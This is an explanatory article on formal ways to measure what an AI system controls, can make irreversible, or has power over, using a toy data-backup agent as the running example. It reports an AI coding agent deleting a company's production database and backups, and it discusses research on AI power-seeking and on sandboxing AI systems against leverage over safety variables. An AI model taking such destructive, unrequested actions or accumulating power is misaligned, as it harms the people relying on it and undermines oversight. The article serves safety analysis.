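# Defining what an AI system controls with reachable sets and viability kernels

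## What is being defined, and the example used throughout

Control theory is the branch of mathematics and engineering that studies how to steer things that change over time, such as aircraft, robots and chemical plants. Two of its basic concepts are the reachable set and the viability kernel. A system's reachable set contains every state it can get to from its current state. The viability kernel of a condition, such as an aircraft staying above a minimum height, contains every state from which some way of acting keeps the condition true forever. AI safety researchers want to be equally exact about what a given AI system controls, what it could change beyond repair, and how powerful it is.

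*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes two worries that create a need to measure power. An AI system may accumulate power because power helps with almost any goal, and people may lose control to AI systems through many small transfers that are each unremarkable. Checking for either requires a way to measure power, but the candidate measures disagree. In simulations of small random environments, Ruiz-Serra et al. scored states by three related quantities, two of them existing measures of power. The scores were correlated, but they agreed on which state was best only about half the time. A claim that one position is more powerful than another therefore means little without a stated measure.

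### Control, irreversibility and power

Control is defined for a particular outcome and concerns whether the system can bring it about. One exact definition comes from Cartesian frames, a formalism that describes a world by what an agent can choose and what its environment can do. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) gives this definition in terms of ensuring and preventing. An agent can ensure an outcome if it has an action that produces the outcome whatever the environment does. It can prevent the outcome if it has an action that rules the outcome out whatever the environment does. The agent controls the outcome if it can both ensure and prevent it.

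The double requirement matches ordinary usage fairly well, but it is a poor guide to risk. Suppose a system can wipe a disk at any moment but cannot stop the disk from failing on its own. The system can ensure that the data are lost but cannot prevent it, so by this definition it does not control whether the data survive, even though it is a threat to them. For safety, it is better to assess what a system can ensure separately from what it can prevent. The same paper also defines a weaker notion, manageability, for outcomes that an agent can ensure if other agents behave in particular ways.

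Irreversibility is a separate concept. It concerns what can no longer be undone, and it depends on whose actions count. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a firm whose software serves car-rental companies, along with all the backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. The company's founder and its infrastructure provider told the press within days that the data had been recovered, and Leib (2026) reported the recovery in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The loss may well have been irreversible if only the agent could act, with the commands it had, but it was reversible if we count everyone who could help with a recovery.

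Lastly, power is about how much a system can do overall rather than any one result. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which philosophers call the dispositional view. Money is power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and a person in physical restraints has little power because most goals are out of reach. Under the paper's definition, one action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states in which the system has more power.

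These questions can have different answers for the same event. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database has done something irreversible, and has probably reduced what it can do next. An agent that obtains an administrator's password has gained a great deal of power, but the company can take it all back by changing the password if someone notices in time.

### States, actions, disturbances and rewards

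Exact answers need a model. A *state* is a complete description of the modelled situation at one moment, so anything the modeller leaves out of it cannot affect later calculations. Modellers often leave out history, which some conditions depend on. "Never enter the room", for example, is a condition on a whole path, and knowing who is in the room now is not enough to check it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that if the state records the history that led to it, conditions on paths become ordinary conditions on states. Recording history this way makes the number of states much larger.

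An *action* is something the system can choose to do in a state. A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action the system takes in each state. Unlike a schedule of actions set in advance, a policy lets the system respond to what has happened. A *disturbance* is anything that affects the next state and that the system does not choose, such as a hardware fault, a power cut or a person's decision. Time moves in steps, and the *horizon* is the number of future steps a calculation covers. The horizon matters because a system may be able to guarantee that a service runs for the next hour but not for a year.

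A *Markov decision process* (MDP) combines these pieces. For every state *s* and action *a*, it gives the probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that the next state is *s′*. For a fixed state and action, these probabilities add up to 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. A full MDP also has a *reward*, a number that scores each state. A system that pursues a reward tries to collect as much of it as possible over time. Usually a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ<sup>*t*</sup>, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1.

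The reward describes a goal, and the rest of the model describes the world and what the system can do in it. Much of the work on power keeps the two separate. Turner and colleagues begin with what they call a rewardless MDP, which has only states, actions and transition probabilities, then ask what happens under many different rewards. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) calls the same object a "controlled Markov process". The separation suits AI safety, where people may know the environment a system will run in without knowing exactly which reward it will end up pursuing.

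Modellers can average over the probabilities of a disturbance, or they can ask only which next states are possible and plan for the worst of them. Tsiokos (2026) takes the second approach in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, where a move in a small artificial world counts as safe only if every next state with a probability above zero is safe. This definition treats a fault with one chance in ten the same as a fault with one chance in a billion. That is sensible where even one failure is unacceptable, but it can be useless where some risk is unavoidable, because no position may count as safe.

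### Three families of answer

Control theory defines what a system controls using three sets of states: those the system can reach if disturbances help, those it can reach regardless of disturbances, and those from which it can keep a condition true forever. Each state is either in a given set or not, and defining the sets doesn't require a reward.

Empowerment, a quantity from information theory, is the most information, in bits, that a system's actions can carry about a later state. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of states the system can reach in a given number of steps. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) takes this interpretation from earlier work.

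Attainable utility is the best score a system could achieve on a given goal from a given state. Turner and colleagues average it over many possible goals, normalise the result and call it POWER.

The first two families count a reachable state whether or not anyone could ever want it, so a system may get a high empowerment score for its influence over things that matter to nobody. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which an assistant built to maximise a person's empowerment chooses an interface with many irrelevant effects over one that lets the person attain every goal they might hold. Measures based on goals avoid this problem, but somebody has to decide which goals to include in the average and how to weight them.

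An analyst can use several measures on one model. Tsiokos computes both a viability kernel and empowerment for the same artificial world, using the kernel to determine whether a system can continue to exist under its constraints and empowerment to determine whether the system's choices affect anything outside it.

### Where viability theory came from

Reachable sets are a standard concept in control theory. Viability kernels come from a narrower school around the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin. In *Viability Theory*, Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011) date its beginning to 1976, when Aubin tried to express mathematically the two nouns in the title of the biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. He expressed chance as *x′*(*t*) ∈ *F*(*x*(*t*)), where *x*(*t*) is the state at time *t*, *x′*(*t*) is its rate of change, and *F* gives a set of permitted rates. An ordinary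 differential equation would give only one rate, but here several futures can start from the same state. He expressed necessity as *x*(*t*) ∈ *K* at every time *t*, where *K* is the set of states that satisfy the constraints.

Nagumo's theorem on ordinary differential equations, a forerunner of viability theory, gives the condition under which a solution can stay inside a set: at every point of the set, the direction of motion must not lead out of it. Viability theory added a new attitude to goals. Optimal control, the dominant approach, looks for the path that scores best by some criterion. In *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, Aubin and Cellina (1982) object that this assumes a decision-maker in charge of the system, perfect knowledge of the future, and a choice made once and for all at the start. Economies and biological species meet none of these conditions. They only have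 to stay within the limits of what they can survive, and they can adjust as they go.

An AI agent does have something like a decision-maker inside it, so the objection does not fully apply, but the method is still useful. In what Aubin and colleagues call the inverse approach, one first fixes a property and then looks for the starting states from which at least one future, or every future, has it. A company that deploys an agent can often state the condition it wants kept, but has a much poorer idea of what the agent will try to do.

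Two further parts of the theory bear on AI. Aubin and his colleagues use the word "tyches" for disturbances that the regulator does not choose, and they distinguish guarding against the worst of them from doing well on average. Alongside the kernel, the theory also defines the capture basin, the set of states from which a chosen target can be reached in finite time. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) notes that this is close to reachability in control theory. It applies both ideas to a model with three variables (atmospheric carbon, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy) to find the states from which the world can respect a climate limit without economic output falling below a minimum. The definitions are not specific to aircraft or economies, so they also apply to an AI agent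 with a handful of commands, which is a much simpler case.

### An agent that looks after a company's data

In the example used throughout, an AI agent looks after a company's data. Four states are enough to distinguish the measures. In state A, the service is running and a backup exists. In state B, the service is running without a backup. In state C, the service is down but the backup exists. In state D, the data are permanently lost. At each step the agent observes the state and takes one of three actions: wait, save, or delete the backup. The only disturbance is a fault, which occurs with probability 0.1 per step except where the outcome is certain.

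| Present state | Wait | Save | Delete the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A**: running, backup exists | A (0.9) or C (0.1) | A (0.9) or C (0.1) | B (certain) |
| **B**: running, no backup | B (0.9) or D (0.1) | A (0.9) or D (0.1) | B (0.9) or D (0.1) |
| **C**: down, backup exists | C (certain) | A (certain) | D (certain) |
| **D**: data lost for good | D (certain) | D (certain) | D (certain) |

Each cell lists the possible next states with their probabilities. "Save" stands for whatever work the backup system needs. In A, a good copy already exists, so saving has the same results as waiting. In B, the agent makes a new copy, and a fault before the copy is finished destroys the data. In C, the agent uses the copy to restore the service. Deleting in B has the same results as waiting, because there is no backup to delete.

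To keep the arithmetic short, the table assumes that a restoration always succeeds and that a fault never coincides with a deletion, although a real system guarantees neither. It also uses a fault rate of one in ten per step, which is far higher than any company would tolerate, because at a realistic rate the measures would differ only in later decimal places.

State D is more questionable, because the table assumes it is permanent. No action leads out of it, and the model includes nobody else who could help. PocketOS would have looked like D on the afternoon of the deletion, but an accurate model of that case would need some way back. The table also contains no reward. The transitions would be the same whether the agent was trying to keep the service up, cut the storage bill, or do something its owners have not thought of.

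## Setting up the model: actions, disturbances and who moves first

The table for the data agent leaves out rewards, but drawing up such a table still requires judgements about where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, which actions count as the agent's own, and what else can happen while it acts. Depending on those judgements, the same software can count as controlling a great deal or nothing at all.

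### Where the system ends

We can draw the boundary between agent and environment in several places. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives the example of a corporation, which we can treat as a single agent or as a collection of departments or individual employees. Everything outside the boundary belongs to the environment, including other agents and their choices.

In the data example, the line runs around the agent alone, yet in the table choosing "save" in state C always leads to a successful restoration. Suppose the company now requires an employee to approve each restoration. If the employee is outside the line, "save" in C leads either to A or back to C, depending on the employee's decision. If we draw the line around the agent and the employee together, the restoration is certain again. Both models are correct, but the first describes what the agent can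 do alone and the second what the pair can do.

The list of actions should contain everything the system could choose, including actions nobody expects it to take. Presumably nobody at PocketOS thought of deleting the backups as one of the coding agent's tasks, but the agent was able to do it. A model that listed only the agent's intended tasks would have left this action out.

The level of detail also matters, and the right choice depends on what the analyst wants to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) gives the example of votes in the early European Economic Community. The outcome of a vote on border protection could be described as yes or no, as the number of millions to spend, or as a full record of who voted which way. In the data example, state A covers both a fresh backup and one that is three months old, so the model cannot represent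 an agent's power to let backups go stale.

### Some disturbance or every disturbance

Write *f*(*s*, *a*, *d*) for the state that follows when the system takes action *a* in state *s* and disturbance *d* occurs. Let *D* be the set of disturbances the model allows, and let *T* be a set of target states. "The system can get to *T* in one step" might mean either of two things:

- Some action works for some disturbance: ∃*a* ∃*d* ∈ *D* such that *f*(*s*, *a*, *d*) ∈ *T*.
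- Some action works for every disturbance: ∃*a* such that ∀*d* ∈ *D*, *f*(*s*, *a*, *d*) ∈ *T*.

Suppose the service is in state B, running without a backup, and the target is A. If the agent saves and no fault occurs, it reaches A, but if a fault occurs, the data are lost. The first statement, which treats disturbances as helpful, is therefore true, and the second, which treats them as hostile, is false. "Hostile" here means only that we plan for the worst case. We can also treat disturbances as random and report the probability of reaching A, which here is 0.9.

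The second statement has a long history in the study of voting. A group of players is effective for a set of outcomes if it can guarantee that the result falls in that set, and an effectivity function lists these sets for each group. *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly, 1999) builds a logic on this idea.

The contents of *D* matter as much as the quantifier. Adding a disturbance can only shrink what the system can guarantee and enlarge what it might reach, so no choice of *D* is cautious for every purpose. A company that relies on the agent to protect its data should include every fault it can think of. A company that worries about the agent forcing a deletion should be more careful about adding disturbances, because each one can make the agent look weaker. For example, including an engineer who might step in makes the model falsely reassuring if the engineer would in fact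 be asleep.

### One step as a matrix

Cartesian frames put the one-step case in a convenient form. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defines a frame over a set *W* of possible worlds as a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a rule that gives a world *a* · *e* for each agent option *a* and environment option *e*. A small frame is simply a matrix. From state A, the data agent's frame is:

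| | No fault | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | A | C |
| **Save** | A | C |
| **Delete the backup** | B | B |

The notions of ensuring and preventing now become statements about rows. For any set *S* of worlds:

- *S* is in Ensure if there is an *a* such that *a* · *e* ∈ *S* for every *e*, so that some row lies entirely inside *S*.
- *S* is in Prevent if there is an *a* such that *a* · *e* ∉ *S* for every *e*, so that some row lies entirely outside *S*.
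- *S* is in Control if it is in both.

State D cannot follow from A in one step, so let *W* be {A, B, C}. The bottom row contains only B, so the agent can ensure {B}, and it can prevent {B} by waiting. It therefore controls {B}, and by the same reasoning it controls {A, C}. Those are the only sets it controls, and they answer a single question, namely whether the backup will exist. The agent does not control {A, B}, which is the condition that the service is running. It can ensure this by deleting the backup, but no row avoids both A and B, so it cannot prevent it. (That deletion guarantees a running service is a quirk of the table, in which a fault never coincides with a deletion.)

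The agent's position changes from state to state. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, gives names to the four possible combinations of ensuring and preventing, and for the permanent loss of the data all four occur in the example:

| Present state | Can the agent ensure D next? | Can it prevent D next? | Wang's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | No | Yes | Adverse determination |
| **B** | No | No | Full inability |
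| **C** | Yes | Yes | Full control |
| **D** | Yes | No | Positive determination |

Whatever the agent does, the next state cannot be D if it starts in A and must be D if it starts in D. An agent "ensures" any outcome that would have happened anyway, so crediting it with the outcome also requires comparing what its different actions would lead to.

Wang suggests that a robust sandbox for an AI system may require full inability over critical safety variables, meaning that the system can neither force a breach nor guarantee that none occurs, since it could use the power to guarantee safety as leverage. This requirement makes sense for a system that has no reason to affect the variable, but it is a poor rule for one whose job is to protect something. The data agent meets the requirement in B, where one fault destroys everything, and fails it in C, where it could restore the service.

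Frames also show what happens when a system has several tools. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) proves that, leaving aside degenerate cases, an agent that chooses which of two games to play can ensure exactly what it could ensure in at least one of them. If the environment chooses the game, the agent can ensure only what it could ensure in both. Garrabrant originally stated the first rule for control as well, but withdrew it after a reader, Ramana Kumar, found a counterexample. Suppose one tool lets an agent guarantee that a service runs but not guarantee an outage, and a second does the reverse. Neither tool alone gives the agent control over the service, but having both does. An audit that examines tools one at a time can therefore miss control that comes from combining them.

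### Who moves first and who sees what

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match. Wang uses it as an example of full inability on both sides, because neither player can force a match or a mismatch when they choose at the same time. If one player sees the other's coin before choosing, that player can force either outcome.

The difference is again the order of the quantifiers. Moving second is easier because the player needs only a suitable action for each thing the other might do (∀*d* ∃*a*), while a player who commits first needs one action that works for every reply (∃*a* ∀*d*). A matrix can represent this advantage if its rows are rules for responding. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) sets up sequential games this way, with each of the second player's strategies a function from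 the first player's choice to a reply. With two choices and two replies, there are four such functions.

In Garrabrant's umbrella example, an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, and the environment decides between rain and sun. The agent can choose from only the first two rows below if it cannot see the weather, and from all four if it can.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Carry** | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
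| **Don't carry** | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| **Carry only if it rains** | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| **Carry only if it is sunny** | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

If the agent cannot see the weather, it controls only whether it has an umbrella. Seeing the weather lets it also control whether its umbrella matches the weather, although it gains no new physical abilities and has no influence on the rain. Information can increase control, so a model has to specify what information the system has when it acts. The data agent sees the present state but not whether a fault is about to occur.

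Matching pennies also shows that even if a system cannot force a breach, the people guarding it may be unable to guarantee that none occurs. Wang shows that inferring the guards' success from the system's inability requires an extra assumption, which games with simultaneous moves can violate. Sometimes neither side can guarantee anything, and the result depends on how their choices combine.

A harder problem arises when a suitable strategy exists but the system cannot tell that it is the right one. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ability in alternating-time temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what agents can bring about over time. An agent with the first kind can identify a strategy that works and carry it out, while an agent with the second might succeed if it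 could make lucky guesses along the way. Formally, the first kind differs only in requiring the agent's strategy to prescribe the same action in any two states that look alike to the agent.

Suppose the data agent's monitoring breaks, so that it can no longer tell A (service running, backup exists) from C (service down, backup exists). It must guarantee that the service is running at the next step. Deleting the backup achieves this in A, because of the quirk noted above, and saving achieves it in C. No action works in both states, because saving in A leaves the service exposed to a fault and deleting in C destroys the data. The agent therefore has the ability only if we allow it to guess which state it is in.

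Even with this condition, we can ask for a strategy that succeeds from the actual state or for one that succeeds from every state the agent considers possible. Jamroga and colleagues call these objective and subjective ability, and *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) makes the same distinction between weakly and strongly uniform strategies. If the actual state is A, the data agent has the objective ability to guarantee a running service, because deletion would work, but it lacks the subjective ability.

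An agent with limited information can sometimes still have power. Jamroga and colleagues describe a coercer who wants a voter to choose a particular candidate but cannot see the ballot, though the voter can hand over proof of the vote. The coercer can still guarantee that the voter either votes as instructed or is punished, by punishing anyone who does not prove they voted that way. This means that a voter who obeys but refuses to hand over the proof is punished too.

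The generous version is the safe one for ruling out threats, because if even a lucky guesser with perfect information could not force a disaster, the real system could not either. It also takes much less computation to check. When people rely on the system to keep something safe, they need the strict version, because the system cannot use a strategy it cannot identify. The strict version is harder to compute, partly because the usual algorithms, which build up an answer one step at a time, do not work for it.

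### An event that no action affects

The definition of control has the awkward consequence that the agent controls nothing if the environment has an option *e*\* that leads to the same world *w*\* whatever the agent does.

To prove that Control is empty, let *S* be any set of worlds. Every row of the matrix contains *w*\*, in the column for *e*\*. If *w*\* is in *S*, no row lies entirely outside *S*, so the agent cannot prevent *S*. If *w*\* is not in *S*, no row lies entirely inside *S*, so the agent cannot ensure it. Either way, *S* fails one half of the test, so it is not in Control.

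Garrabrant's illustration is a meteor that strikes before the agent is born. Adding that one column to the umbrella matrix removes all of the agent's control, including control over its own umbrella. The data agent faces the same situation in state B, where a fault leads to D under every action:

| | No fault | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | B | D |
| **Save** | A | D |
| **Delete the backup** | B | D |

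By this definition, an agent controls *S* only if it has one option that puts the world in *S* in every column and another that keeps the world out of *S* in every column. The agent in B therefore controls nothing, not even whether a backup will exist at the next step, however rare faults are. Hardly any real system controls anything in this sense, because a big enough earthquake will defeat most plans.

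One reply is to assume that the event doesn't happen. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) mentions an operation for this, which yields claims such as "assuming there is no meteor, the agent controls whether it has an umbrella". Deleting the fault column from the matrix for B leaves a single column, and the agent then controls whether it gets to A. This is reasonable as long as the claim states the assumption. But each deleted column can make the system look more capable, and an analyst could make almost any system look all-powerful by deleting all but one, because "works for some disturbance" and "works for every disturbance" then mean the same thing.

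The other reply is to require only a high probability. The agent can ensure *S* at level *p* if some action puts the world in *S* with probability at least *p*, and can prevent *S* at level *p* if some action keeps the world out of *S* with probability at least *p*. In B, saving leads to A with probability 0.9 and waiting avoids A for certain, so the agent controls whether it gets to A at *p* = 0.9 but not at *p* = 0.95. The level has to be above 0.5. Otherwise, an agent watching a fair coin would count as controlling it, since heads and not-heads each have probability 0.5 whatever the agent does.

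*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offers some support for the second reply. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1, and concedes that it is very unlikely in practice. But an agent that maximises its expected score on some goal would find it almost as attractive to be able to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. A definition under which a tiny risk means the agent has no control is therefore a bad way to predict what such an agent would want.

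Requiring success with high probability suits faults, which have measurable rates, but the probability needs a time horizon. An agent that waits in B keeps the data for one step with probability 0.9, but for ten steps with probability of only about 0.35. This approach suits people less well, because an opponent who can see the system's goal does not act at a fixed rate. A mixed model that uses probabilities for faults and the worst case for opponents is often more sensible.

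### When everyone would go along

Leaving out the ways people might resist causes the opposite error. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would defer. Given how the others are disposed to behave, each person can bring about any possible order, so on Tarsney's definition each has absolute power.

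In terms of frames, the example fixes everyone else's behaviour, so each person's matrix has one column. If the others can refuse and an order needs everyone's consent, nobody can guarantee any particular pizza. More generally, when we count every response the others could make, two people cannot both have full control over the same thing. If one could guarantee mushrooms and the other could guarantee no mushrooms, both could act at once, and the pizza would have to both have mushrooms and not have them. Wang proves the general result that if one group has full control over an outcome, everyone outside it has full inability.

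Tarsney uses the case to point out that power in his sense need not be rivalrous, meaning that one person can have it without taking it from another. He adds that power becomes at least partly rivalrous once people want different things and will not defer. A model with fixed human responses can therefore badly overstate an AI system's power. For example, an administrator who has approved every request so far might well balk at a request to delete the backups.

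The worst case can also mislead. If the administrator approves everything without reading it, the right to refuse is not much of a safeguard, and a model that treats refusal as always possible will miss power the agent has in practice. It seems best to compute both figures. The gap between them is the part of the agent's power that depends on people continuing to cooperate.

### Choices to write down

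Two analysts who disagree about how much a system controls may simply have answered these questions differently.

| Choice to write down | In the data example |
|---|---|
| Which people, programs and machines are part of the system? | The agent, with backup software that always obeys it |
| Which actions could it choose, including any that nobody asked for? | Wait, save, delete the backup |
| Which differences between outcomes do the states record? | Whether the service is running, whether a backup exists, whether the data are lost |
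| Which disturbances can occur, and when? | One kind of fault, never during a restoration or a deletion |
| Are disturbances helpful, random or hostile? | Any of these, depending on the question; if random, 0.1 per step |
| What does the system know when it acts, and which states look alike to it? | It can tell all four states apart, but cannot foresee a fault |
| Do other people respond in a fixed way, or could they do anything open to them? | Nobody else acts |
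| Which events does the analyst assume away, and what probability is high enough? | No further events; a guarantee means certainty unless a level is given |
| How many steps ahead does the calculation look? | One so far |

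## Working out what the system can reach and what it can force

A single step rarely shows what a system can do. In state C, the service is down and a backup exists. The data agent cannot get from there to state B, where the service is running without a backup, in one step, but it can in two, by restoring the service and then deleting the backup. Answering questions about longer sequences requires sets of states.

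### Forwards from a start, backwards from a target

A forward reachable set contains the states the system can reach from a given starting state. A backward reachable set contains the states from which the system can reach a given target. The backward set is called the capture basin in viability theory, and the definition Kittel and colleagues use also allows for a constraint that the path must respect.

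Each set has a possible and a guaranteed version, depending on whether disturbances help or hinder:

- The *possible reachable set* of *s* contains every state that some policy can reach from *s* under some sequence of disturbances.
- The *guaranteed reachable set* of *s* contains every state that some policy can reach from *s* under every sequence of disturbances.
- The *possible capture basin* of a target *T* contains every state from which some policy gets into *T* under some sequence of disturbances.
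- The *guaranteed capture basin* of *T* contains every state from which some policy gets into *T* under every sequence of disturbances.

The number of steps can be any finite number up to the horizon, if there is one. It may be zero, so every state can reach itself.

In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial on the continuous-time theory, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) use "tube" for the states from which a system can reach a target at some point within a period, and "set" for the states from which it can be in the target exactly at the end. Safety questions usually need the tube, because a check at the final moment would miss an outage that started and ended earlier. The four definitions above are of the tube kind.

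### The backward algorithm

When the number of states is finite, a short procedure finds the guaranteed capture basin of *T*:

1. Start with the target, *S*<sub>0</sub> = *T*.
2. Add every state that has an action all of whose outcomes lie in the current set: *S*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *S*<sub>*i*</sub> ∪ {*s* : ∃*a* ∀*d* ∈ *D*, *f*(*s*, *a*, *d*) ∈ *S*<sub>*i*</sub>}.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

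Replacing "all of whose outcomes lie" with "at least one of whose outcomes lies" gives the possible capture basin. Every round except the last adds at least one state, so the procedure stops after at most as many rounds as there are states. The procedure also produces a policy, which is to take the action that got each state added when the system is in that state.

Game theorists call the resulting set an attractor. *Games on Graphs* (2024) gives the standard proof that the opponent can keep the system away from the target for ever from any state outside the attractor. In such a state, every action has at least one outcome that is also outside, because otherwise the procedure would have added the state. The opponent can therefore pick an outside outcome every time. This guarantee depends on the opponent seeing the action before responding, so it fails in games like matching pennies, where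 both players choose simultaneously.

The idea is old in control theory. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) worked backwards from a target that a system had to be in at a fixed final step. At each step, they first found the points that every disturbance would carry into the next set, then the states from which some control leads to those points. They argued that a guarantee requires treating nature as an adversary that acts after the controller, with full knowledge of what has happened. Their intended applications included spacecraft re-entry, where engineers may know the limits of a disturbance but not its probabilities.

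For the data agent, take D (data lost) as the target. State C joins in the first round, because deleting the backup there leads to D for certain. State B does not join, because every action has an outcome without a fault, and that outcome is A or B. State A does not join either, since deleting leads to B and the other actions may leave the agent in A. The second round adds nothing, so the guaranteed capture basin of D is {C, D}. The other targets work the same way:

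| Target | Possible capture basin | Guaranteed capture basin |
|---|---|---|
| **A**: running, backup exists | A, B, C | A, C |
| **B**: running, no backup | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| **C**: down, backup exists | A, B, C | C |
| **D**: data lost for good | A, B, C, D | C, D |

To find what the agent can reach from a given state, look for the rows whose basins contain that state:

| Start | Possible reachable set | Guaranteed reachable set |
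|---|---|---|
| **A** | A, B, C, D | A, B |
| **B** | A, B, C, D | B |
| **C** | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| **D** | D | D |

A list of the single states the agent can force leaves out some guarantees. For example, by saving in B, the agent guarantees that the next state is A or D, although it can't guarantee either one alone. So if several states count as success, the algorithm should start from all of them together.

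Mitchell's *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* shows that a forward calculation can give the wrong answer to this kind of question. In its example, a point moves right at constant speed with a wall ahead, and someone steers it up or down. The forward calculation collects every place that, for each way of steering, the point reaches from at least one start in a given region. If the starting region is tall, the calculation raises a false alarm about a short wall that the point can always steer around, because different steering can bring the point to the same place from different starts. If the region is short, the calculation misses a tall wall that some starts cannot avoid, because the point need not hit any particular spot on it. Working backwards from the whole wall gives the right answer in both cases.

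### Continuous time

An aircraft has infinitely many possible states, so no procedure can add them to a set one at a time. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, treat the problem as a game between two players. One player chooses a control *a* to keep the system out of a target set of unsafe states, such as those in which two aircraft are within five miles of each other. The other chooses a disturbance *b* to push the system into that set. The state *x* changes at the rate *x′* = *f*(*x*, *a*, *b*).

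The method replaces the yes-or-no question with a number. Choose a function *g* that is positive outside the target and zero or negative inside it, such as the distance to the target's edge. The game runs from a time *t* < 0 until time 0, and its value is the lowest *g* along the path when both sides play as well as they can:

*V*(*x*, *t*) = inf<sub>γ</sub> sup<sub>*a*</sub> min<sub>*t* ≤ *s* ≤ 0</sub> *g*(*x*(*s*))

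Here γ is the disturbance's rule for responding to the control, which can use the control's past and present choices but not its future ones. If *V* is positive, the control can keep the system out of the target for the whole period, and *V* measures how close the system comes to it. If *V* is negative, the disturbance can force the system into the target. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) likewise defines the unsafe region as the states from which the disturbance can force entry whatever the controller does.

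The value function solves a Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

∂*V*/∂*t* + min{0, *H*(*x*, ∇*V*)} = 0, with *V*(*x*, 0) = *g*(*x*) and *H*(*x*, *p*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> min<sub>*b*</sub> *p* · *f*(*x*, *a*, *b*)

*H* is the rate at which *V* changes along the path when the control pushes *V* up and the disturbance pushes it down. Taking the minimum of *H* and 0 ensures that *V* never rises as the period gets longer, just as the finite algorithm only adds states. Without this minimum, a control could count as safe even if it drove the system into the target and out the other side before time 0.

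Suppose a disk has *x* gigabytes free, an agent can clear up to 2 gigabytes an hour, and users can add up to 3. The unsafe states are those with no space left, and *g*(*x*) = *x*. At worst the free space shrinks by 1 gigabyte an hour, so *V*(*x*, *t*) = *x* + *t*, where *t* is negative. With 10 gigabytes free, the value over nine hours is 1, so the agent can keep at least 1 gigabyte free for that long. Over eleven hours the value is −1, so the users can fill the disk whatever the agent does.

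To find out what an AI system can force, we swap the roles so that the system tries to reach the target and the disturbance tries to prevent it. The sign convention also varies. In *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) use a positive value to mean that the controller can complete its task despite the worst disturbance. Their tasks include reaching a target by a deadline, avoiding an obstacle until a deadline, and doing both at once.

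Because γ can respond to the control's present choice, the disturbance has a slight advantage. Mitchell and colleagues deliberately give this advantage to whichever side is trying to enlarge the unsafe set, so that errors are on the side of caution. An analyst asking whether an AI system could force a disaster should likewise give the advantage to the AI system. *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026) assumes the Isaacs condition, which requires *H* to be the same whichever side moves first. Under this condition, it makes no difference which side gets the advantage. The condition fails for a system whose direction of motion depends on whether the two sides' choices match, as in matching pennies.

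*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample to the usual claim that a value of exactly zero means the disturbance wins. A point drifts steadily towards a single unsafe spot, and the control and the disturbance both push it sideways. The disturbance must push fully left or fully right at every instant. The control waits until the disturbance has moved the point off course, then pushes the same way as hard as it can, so the disturbance can no longer bring the point back. The control therefore wins even though the value is zero. The usual claim holds if the disturbance can also take intermediate values and the unsafe set includes its boundary. The paper adds that practitioners need not worry much about this. An analyst can avoid the problem by treating values near zero as unsafe.

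Assuming worst-case disturbances can also be too pessimistic. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the method lets an unknown quantity jump at every instant, even if it is actually fixed or changes slowly.

### What possible reach misses

The possible reachable set from either A or B contains all four states. By this measure, the agent loses nothing when it deletes the backup, because it might later make a new one without a fault. The measure counts a state the agent can reach only with luck the same as one it can reach at will.

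The guaranteed reachable set does reflect the loss, because it shrinks from {A, B} to {B}. Before the deletion, the agent could choose whether to have a backup, but afterwards it cannot be sure of getting one again.

### Why guaranteed reach understates harm

"Worst case" means the worst case for whoever is trying to reach the target. For a pilot trying to avoid a collision, the worst disturbance is a gust towards the other aircraft. For an agent trying to destroy data, the worst disturbance is perfectly reliable hardware. A guaranteed capture basin of D therefore assumes an obliging environment, in which no fault ever comes along to finish off the data. The assumptions about who is pushing towards D change the answer completely:

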